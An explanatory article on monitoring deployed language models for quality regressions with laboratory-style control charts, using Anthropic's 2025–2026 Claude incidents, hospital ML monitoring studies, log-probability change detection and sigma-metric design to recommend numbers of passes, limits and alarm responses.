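Anthropic traced a drop in the quality of some of Claude's answers from August to early September 2025 to three infrastructure faults. The drop looked at first like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes requests that went to the wrong servers, outputs with odd characters or broken code, and a system that chose lower-quality responses too often. It adds that Anthropic admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

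The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests, according to an extract from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The share stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI, a separate route to the same models, so two companies using the same model could have had quite different experiences.

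If a fault affects a share s of requests and lowers accuracy on them by d points, the average score falls by s × d. Suppose the model in the opening example normally gets 80% right but only 60% on misrouted requests. The table shows the chance of an alarm when the team plots the average of four passes, with an SD of 0.5 points and three-SD limits.

| Share of requests affected | Fall in the average score | Chance of an alarm in one run |
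|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.16 points | 0.4% |
| 4% | 0.8 points | 8% |
| 8% | 1.6 points | 58% |
| 16% | 3.2 points | Over 99.9% |

With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the team would need about 700 passes in a run to detect the fall in the average score 90% of the time. Even if every misrouted request failed completely, the average would drop by only 0.64 points, and the chart would detect the drop 4% of the time. The loss could still be severe for users whose requests went to the wrong servers.

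These figures assume that the fault affects requests at random. If a single server handles all the requests in a pass, each pass has a 0.8% or 16% chance of landing on a faulty server and scoring about 60%, and the other passes look normal. The chance that at least one of four passes lands on a faulty server is 3% at the lower share and 50% at the higher one. This clustering makes the small fault easier to catch and the large one harder, and the chart of single scores would show a faulty pass as clearly as the average does.

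Short faults are also easy to miss between checks. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic on a separate problem that August, when a software rollout lowered the quality of some Claude Opus 4.1 answers for 56.5 hours. A weekly check at a fixed time would have had a one-in-three chance of falling within that period, while a daily check would have done so at least twice.

### Three product changes in spring 2026

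In March and April 2026, users again reported that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the reports to three product changes. These did not affect the API, through which companies use the models in their own software, so a chart of API scores would not have shown the regressions.

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Less delay, but weaker answers |
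| Removal of old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the removal at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Lower coding quality |

At first, neither staff use nor Anthropic's evaluations reproduced the reported problems. The changes reached different users at different times, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

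Each change got through for a different reason. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort made the model slightly less capable, and the company accepted this in return for much shorter delays, but users disagreed with that choice. In laboratory terms, Anthropic had measured the error but set the allowable error too high.

Extra evaluation passes would not have triggered the idle-session bug, because an evaluation that works straight through each task never leaves a session idle for an hour. An unrelated change to how the product displayed reasoning also hid the bug in most of the sessions that staff tested. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

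The instruction to write less capped the text between tool calls at 25 words and most final answers at 100 words. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and found no regression in the evaluations it chose. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one by one and measured the effect on a wider range of tests. On one of them, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each scored 3% lower with the instruction in place.

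If the drop was three percentage points and the score has an SD of one point, a chart of the average of two passes would catch it 89% of the time. Two passes would therefore probably have been enough, but only if Anthropic was running an evaluation whose scores the instruction lowered. Running many evaluations makes it more likely that at least one score will drop by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when two models show a similar drop on the same evaluation.

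This change would have been hard to detect with an outside tracker such as MarginLab's, because four days of 50 attempts each give a standard error of 3.5 points, which is larger than the drop. Anthropic also introduced the instruction on the same day as Opus 4.7, so a tracker that restarts with each new model would have included the drop in the new model's baseline.

Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each task. It also plans gradual rollouts and a waiting period for changes that could make the model less capable. It says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made the fixes possible.

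### Control charts in hospitals

Most published experience of control charts on deployed AI comes from hospitals. In *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023) monitored a model that predicts whether a patient's blood culture will show an infection. The model ran for a year at Amsterdam University Medical Centers and made predictions for 3,035 emergency visits, but doctors did not see the predictions.

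Schinkel and colleagues plotted one point a month for each of several measures. The main one was the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with a positive culture than to one with a negative culture. It ranges from 0.5 for a useless model to 1 for a perfect one. The monthly values averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. No point fell outside the limits, and they concluded that the model was stable and needed no correction.

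However, the chart could not have detected much. An average month had about 253 visits, about 34 with positive cultures. For samples that small, a standard formula gives the monthly AUC an SD of about 0.05, and the spread of the 12 monthly values implies nearly the same SD. The paper reports an SD of 0.02, which is probably the standard error of the yearly average, because 12 monthly values with an SD of 0.02 would almost never span 0.18.

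With an SD of 0.05, three-SD limits lie at 0.63 and 0.93. The AUC would have to fall from 0.78 to about 0.57, not far above guessing, for the chart to have a 90% chance of an alarm within one month. A fall to 0.68 would give an alarm in only one month out of six. The limits were also calculated from the plotted months, so a gradual decline would have widened them. The study is good evidence that the model didn't collapse, but it could easily have missed a moderate decline.

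A chart of the patients did give an alarm. The hospital admitted a smaller share of emergency patients as the year went on, probably because COVID-19 restrictions and treatment were changing. About 11% of the visits involved COVID-19, which was absent from the model's training data. Such a chart can warn a team that the model is receiving cases unlike its training data before the team has enough outcomes to measure its accuracy. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* applies the same idea to medical images, and notes that few earlier studies had gone beyond theory.

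Hospitals with longer experience consider the choice of chart less important. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* describes monitoring a model that the Mayo Clinic has used since 2018, and calls the monitoring algorithm only one step in a larger series of problems. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* expects that finding the cause of an alarm will require the model's developer, clinicians, IT staff and statisticians to work together.

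The best-specified plan so far for monitoring language models in medicine is a proposal without results. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) considers systems in which an AI judge checks another model's output, such as a clinical note. Clinicians would audit a random sample of cases, and a CUSUM chart would track how often they disagreed with the judge. More disagreement could come from a change in the judge, the clinical system or the mix of patients, so an alarm would start a review of all three. The paper also warns against switching off the judge after an alarm without first checking the fallback, because the judge may be blocking unsafe outputs.

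### Detecting a change without measuring quality

A team can check whether a provider has changed a model without asking it hard questions. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" as a prompt and ask for one token in reply. Some providers also return the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its most likely tokens. These values vary slightly between identical requests, but a change to the model usually shifts their averages.

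The test has four steps:

1. Send the prompt several times in each of two periods (ten times in the main experiments).
2. Average the log probability of each token within each period.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences over all the tokens.
4. Shuffle the requests between the periods many times, and count how often the shuffled data give a difference at least as large.

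If few shuffles do, the model or the system serving it has probably changed.

Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models by training them further, removing connections or adding random noise. They compared their test with one based on 100 algebra questions and another that compares longer samples of text. The AUC here is the chance that a test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one.

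| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Comparison of text samples | 0.67 | $146 |

The algebra test, which compared accuracy question by question, did almost as well as the one-token test, and the uncertainty ranges of the top two methods overlap. The one-token test had a clearer advantage for very small changes, and it is cheap enough to run every hour.

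Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 real services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Across six of the providers, they found 36 likely changes in a combined 31 years of tracking, or a little over one per service per year. The rate ranged from 0.8 a year at Chutes to 2.2 at Fireworks. These are statistical detections, so some may be false alarms.

A detection also doesn't show that the model got worse. The test is designed to react to any lasting change in the output, including changes caused by new hardware or serving software, and many of these changes are harmless. A team could use the test to decide when to run a full evaluation, instead of waiting for the next weekly check.

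A test of ten requests would have been little help in detecting Anthropic's routing fault in its early stage. Only 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers then, so there was a 92% chance that none of the ten would reach them. A test that called the API directly would also have missed the product changes of spring 2026.

Another limit is that only 23% of the services Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. For the rest, a customer has to work from the text alone. *You've Changed* (2025) compares the statistical properties of a model's text at different times. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) keeps the cost down by using only the first token of each reply.

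## How would a team set up monitoring with two to four runs?

A team would decide how large a fall matters, divide that fall by the standard deviation of its scores, and use the result to choose the number of passes and the limits. For a three-point fall on a 500-question evaluation, a reasonable scheme is two passes twice a week, plus four passes with tighter limits after every change. This works if scores vary from day to day by about half a point or less.

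### From a tolerable fall to a control rule

Laboratories compare the error they can allow with the noise in their measurements by means of the sigma metric:

sigma = (allowable error − bias) / SD

Bias is a method's constant error. Westgard and three colleagues wrote in a 2022 review that a laboratory can set bias to zero if it only wants to detect changes in a single method. A company can usually do the same. But if its model already scores one point below the level from which the company measures the tolerable three-point fall, the score can fall only two more points.

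Suppose evaluation passes made minutes apart have an SD of 1 point, and a 3-point fall in score matters. With no bias, sigma is 3. Westgard, Bayat and Westgard rate this as marginal in *Analytical Sigma metrics*, on a scale where 6 is world class. Costa-Pallaruelo, García-Osuna and colleagues (2025) say in *Refining quality control strategies in highly automated laboratories* that no start-up rule detects errors 90% of the time when sigma is below 4.

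A model is easier to monitor than a laboratory test with the same sigma. A patient receives a single result, which includes random error, so laboratories reserve 1.65 SDs of the allowable error for it. A laboratory test with a sigma of 3 therefore needs a rule that can detect a shift of only 1.35 SDs. Noise in a model's evaluation score harms no user, so the team can wait for a fall of the full three SDs, which corresponds to a laboratory sigma of 4.65. For a sigma between 4 and 5, Costa-Pallaruelo and colleagues recommend the 1_3s/2_2s/R_4s/4_1s rules with four measurements.

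### Can the team trust the sigma metric?

The result depends heavily on the allowable error. For chloride, the limit is 5% in the United States, 8% in Germany and 3% in Australia at higher concentrations. A method with an SD of 1% and no bias would have a sigma of 5, 8 or 3, depending on the country.

In *Sigma metrics in laboratory medicine revisited*, Oosterhuis and Coskun argue that the usual calculation is also circular. Laboratories often derive the allowable error by multiplying the largest acceptable SD by 1.65, so a method that just meets the requirement has a sigma of 1.65. If they multiplied by 3 instead, the same method would have a sigma of 3. Oosterhuis and Coskun also object that laboratories count bias twice, because the standard table for converting sigma into defect rates already assumes a shift of 1.5 SDs.

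Westgard, Bayat and Westgard (2018) replied in *Mistaken assumptions drive new Six Sigma model off the road* that these critics had misread the industrial method. Bayat, Westgard and Westgard (2024) continued the argument in *The value of Sigma-metrics in laboratory medicine*, which answers a paper that found no value in the approach.

Most of this dispute doesn't affect a model's owner, who needs the ratio of a fall in score to the SD but doesn't have to convert it into a defect rate. The circularity is still a danger, though. Costa-Pallaruelo and colleagues, at their hospital in Barcelona, chose the strictest allowable error that still gave each test a sigma of at least 4. A company would make the same mistake if it raised its tolerable fall from three points to four because its chart couldn't detect a three-point fall.

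### Stricter checks after a change

In *Design of Cost-Effective QC Procedures for Clinical Chemistry Assays*, Westgard (1988) concluded that a laboratory taking two to four measurements per run can have high error detection or few false rejections, but not both. He suggested changing the rule to suit the circumstances. In his cost model for batches of 30 patients' samples, four control measurements gave better quality and more usable output than two when 10% of runs contained an error, but two were more productive when only 1% did. He proposed a sensitive check at the start of the day, followed by a monitoring rule with very few false rejections.

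The Barcelona laboratory used this two-stage design for 35 tests on six analysers, requiring at least 90% error detection at start-up and no more than 5% false rejections during monitoring. The design charts produced seven different plans, too many to manage without automation, so the laboratory adopted two general plans and kept individual ones for ten of the less precise measurements. The study shows that the design is workable, but it doesn't report whether the laboratory caught more errors.

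For a model, the team should use the strict stage after any event that could plausibly cause a regression, such as an update, a move to new servers or a rollback. The table gives the chance of detecting a three-point fall in one run, provided the team plots the average of its passes and has set the limits from the SD of such averages.

| Day-to-day SD | Two passes, three-SD limits | Four passes, three-SD limits | Two passes, lower limit at two SDs | Four passes, lower limit at two SDs |
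|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 99.9% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5 points | 68% | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| 1 point | 29% | 38% | 67% | 75% |

The three-SD limits give a false alarm in 0.27% of runs, and the lower two-SD limit gives one in 2.3%. With a day-to-day SD of half a point, four passes and the two-SD limit suit the strict stage. Two passes and the three-SD limits suit routine monitoring, where the team has another chance to detect a missed fall a few days later.

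A server move shouldn't change the score, so the team can compare scores after the move with the existing mean. After a deliberate update, the team should run four passes of each version on the same day and compare them question by question. If the day's conditions affect both versions equally, the difference between their averages has the same SD as a single version's four-pass average when the day-to-day SD is half a point. The 99% figure therefore applies here too, but only to a fall on these particular questions.

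### More questions, more passes or more frequent checks?

If D is the day-to-day SD and S the SD between passes on the same day, the average of N passes has an SD of √(D² + S²/N). Doubling the number of similar questions halves S², and doubling the passes halves S²/N. Asking 1,000 questions once therefore makes the charted average as precise as asking 500 twice, and requires the same number of answers.

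Adding new questions is still better when a company can get good ones, because they also test more of what its users ask. But the team will need a new baseline for the larger set.

Neither reduces D, which all of a day's passes share, so the team may also need to test on more days.

The next table compares three ways to use four passes a week. It shows the average number of days from the start of a lasting three-point fall to the first alarm. The averages assume three-SD limits, evenly spaced checks, and conditions that vary independently from one check to the next.

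| Schedule | No day-to-day variation | Day-to-day SD 0.5 points | Day-to-day SD 1 point | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes once a week | 3.5 days | 4.3 days | 15 days | 7 years |
| Two passes twice a week | 2.2 days | 3.4 days | 10 days | 3.6 years |
| One pass four times a week | 2.6 days | 3.8 days | 8.3 days | 1.8 years |

Two passes twice a week are the best choice unless scores differ a lot from day to day. In that case, the team should run fewer passes per day, on more days. More frequent checks also produce a baseline sooner.

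Staff time can change the best number of passes per check. If each check has a fixed cost F and each pass costs P, running (S/D)√(F/P) passes per check gives the most precise long-term average for a given budget. With S = 1 and D = 0.5, that is two passes if F = P and four if F = 4P.

How often to check also depends on how much harm a fault can do before the team detects it. Some laboratories withhold patients' results until the next control run passes, and space the runs so that they expect to release less than one unreliable result because of an undetected fault. A chatbot's answers, however, go out immediately. If a service gives 10,000 answers a day and the evaluation represents them well, a three-point fall adds 300 wrong answers a day. Detecting the fall in 3.4 days instead of 4.3 would prevent about 270 wrong answers. Catching it before release would prevent all of them, which is a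 good reason to spend more on the strict stage.

No schedule in the table would suit a company that can tolerate a fall of only one point. With a day-to-day SD of half a point, four passes detect such a fall 6% of the time. *Guidance for Improving Statistical QC Frequency Strategy for Multitest Analyzers* (Westgard, 2021) lists what laboratories can try in such cases. They can reconsider the allowable error, accept more risk, make the measurement more precise, add control measurements, monitor patients' results or move the test to another analyser. If all of this fails, doctors have to review the results more closely. For a model, the equivalent would be for people to read more of its answers.

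### What changes with 20 metrics?

A company may chart many metrics, such as accuracy, refusals and output format. With 20 independent metrics and a 0.27% false-alarm rate on each, the chance of at least one false alarm per check is 1 − 0.9973²⁰, or 5.3%. The chance rises to 20% if the rate on each metric is 1.08%, as it is for the 1_3s rule with four measurements. Westgard and Westgard give a figure of 64% for medical screening panels of 20 tests, with two-SD limits and one measurement per test.

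The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the total false-alarm rate the team will accept by the number of metrics. For a total of 1%, each of the 20 charts gets 0.05%, and its limits widen to 3.48 SDs. The next table shows how much the wider limits reduce detection, assuming four passes, a day-to-day SD of half a point, and a three-point fall in one metric.

| Method | Chance of any false alarm per check | Detection of the fall |
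|---|---|---|
| Three-SD limits, no correction | 5.3% | 89% |
| Limits at 3.48 SDs | 1.0% | 78% |
| Limits at 3.82 SDs | 0.27% | 66% |
| Three-SD limits, confirmed the next day beyond two SDs on the same side | 0.12% | 88% |

Wider limits also lower the detection rate in laboratories. *Management of Cytomegalovirus, Epstein-Barr Virus, and HIV Viral Load Quality Control Data* gives an estimated detection rate for an Epstein-Barr virus test of 96.6% with three-SD limits and 86.0% with 3.5-SD limits.

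Confirming an alarm the next day keeps almost all the sensitivity and needs extra passes only for the metric that raised the alarm. But it delays the decision by a day and misses faults that disappear overnight.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of alarms that are false. It ranks the metrics from most to least suspicious and loosens the threshold with each rank. At a 1% setting, a single falling metric still has to meet the strict 0.05% threshold. If five metrics fall together, their threshold is 0.25%, which is close to three-SD limits. The procedure makes it easier to detect a regression that affects several metrics, but hardly helps when only one metric falls.

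All these calculations treat the metrics as independent. But a busy server may lower many scores at once, so false alarms will come in clusters and a Bonferroni correction will be stricter than necessary.

A team can also reduce the number of charts it checks often. *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* describes "sentinel" tests, which are especially sensitive to faults in an analyser and can stand in for its other tests. For a model, a long task with strict formatting might serve as a sentinel, but the team should first check that its scores respond to known faults.

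Metrics don't all need the same limits either. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) sorts failures into six categories, including factual errors, privacy and security risks, and harmful or out-of-scope advice. A team could use such categories to decide how high a false alarm rate to allow on each metric. Suppose it watches only for falls and allows a false alarm rate of 1% on three safety metrics and 0.1% on the other 17. The overall false alarm rate is then 4.6% per check, and the charts detect a three-point fall 97% of the time on the safety metrics and 88% of the time on the rest. With equal limits and the same overall rate, they would detect it 92% of the time on every metric.

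### What should happen after an alarm?

Under the French recommendations, laboratories first rule out a bad control sample, then find the cause, the tests affected and the time the problem began. For a model, the team should look for failed requests and timeouts, regrade the stored answers to check the grader, and rerun the affected evaluation the same day, alongside the old version if possible. If the score is still low, another run the next day will show whether the drop was limited to one day.

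Everyone should know in advance how many reruns the rule allows, because each one lowers the chance of detecting a regression. If the team accepts the model as soon as any two-pass run raises no alarm, and the runs are independent, the chance of detecting a three-point fall drops from 68% to 46% with one rerun and 31% with two.

Parvin and colleagues defended a limited form of repetition in 2012. In the version Westgard and Westgard describe, the laboratory repeats the controls once after a reading beyond two SDs, then rejects the run if it breaks the 2_2s rule. Westgard and Westgard accept that this is better than plain two-SD limits, but fear that staff who are allowed one repeat will soon run several. A Westgard QC blog post adds that nobody can tell from the records whether a repeat was meant to gather information or get rid of an alarm. The next-day confirmation in the table has the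 same weakness unless the team records every result and allows only one rerun.

Suppose the baseline is 80% and a routine run of two passes averages 77.2%, below its limit of 77.4%. The next day, four passes average 77.9%, which confirms the alarm because it is below the two-SD limit of 78.6% for four passes. The team should estimate the drop from the second run alone, since the first run drew attention only because its score was so low. The estimated drop is 2.1 points, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.9 to 3.3.

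The interval includes a three-point fall, so the team should roll back if a recent update is the likely cause. The team would generally roll back after a confirmed alarm unless the evidence rules out an intolerable fall. For a safety metric, the team should roll back first and confirm afterwards, provided the old version is still available and safe.

Sometimes the team has nothing to roll back because the provider made the change. *Test Before You Deploy* suggests adapting the prompt, revising the workflow or switching to a fallback, and then testing again. The team also has to consider the answers the model has already given. After a breakdown, the French recommendations allow a laboratory to retest 10% of the affected samples, or the square root of their number. For 10,000 conversations since the last good check, the team would review 1,000 or 100.

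Before the first alarm, the company should name who can roll back an update and who can dismiss an alarm. The engineer on call should be able to roll back without asking anyone, because delay usually does more harm than an unnecessary rollback. Only someone who did not work on the update should be able to dismiss an alarm, since the people who built it have the most reason to call the alarm false. Staff can easily override an alarm. In a 2021 survey covered by the review from Westgard and his colleagues, only 48% of laboratories said they never release patients' results after a control fails.

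### How do the costs of errors change the limits?

As before, C is the cost of a false alarm and π the chance that a regression is present. B is now the benefit of catching the regression at this check instead of a later one. For a fall of d SDs of the plotted average, the best lower limit is

d/2 + ln[(1 − π)C / (πB)] / d

The limit, in SDs below the mean, follows from the likelihood ratio used earlier to show why averaging works. Because of the logarithm, the limit changes little when the costs change, so rough estimates of the costs are good enough.

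The table applies the formula to four passes with a day-to-day SD of half a point. A three-point fall is then 4.24 times the SD of the four-pass average. The costs and chances are invented.

| Situation | Chance of a regression | B/C | Limit below the mean | False alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor metric, routine check | 1% | 1 | 2.3 points | 0.07% | 85% |
| Ordinary metric, routine check | 1% | 10 | 1.9 points | 0.4% | 94% |
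| Ordinary metric, after an update | 10% | 10 | 1.5 points | 1.8% | 98% |
| Safety metric, routine check | 1% | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 5.7% | 99.6% |
| Safety metric, after an update | 10% | 1,000 | 0.7 points | 16% | 99.9% |

The rows for the ordinary metric justify the two-stage design in terms of cost. The costs are the same in both rows, but a regression is more likely after an update, so the limit should be tighter then.

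For the safety metric, the tighter limit is better than the ordinary one despite its high false-alarm rate of 5.7%. With the tighter limit, the combined harm from missed regressions and false alarms is equivalent to about 0.10 false alarms per routine check, compared with 0.57 with the ordinary limit.

Such frequent alarms are tolerable only if the response is quick and causes little disruption. With three independent safety metrics at the routine limit, 16% of checks would raise at least one false alarm. If each one triggered a rollback, C would be much higher and the limits would have to be wider. The team could instead respond to an alarm by running a fresh set of passes and spending an hour reading the worst answers, and roll back as soon as either reveals a real problem.

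The team should investigate some safety failures immediately, even if the average score hasn't moved, rather than wait for it to cross a control limit. One example is a model revealing one patient's record to another patient.
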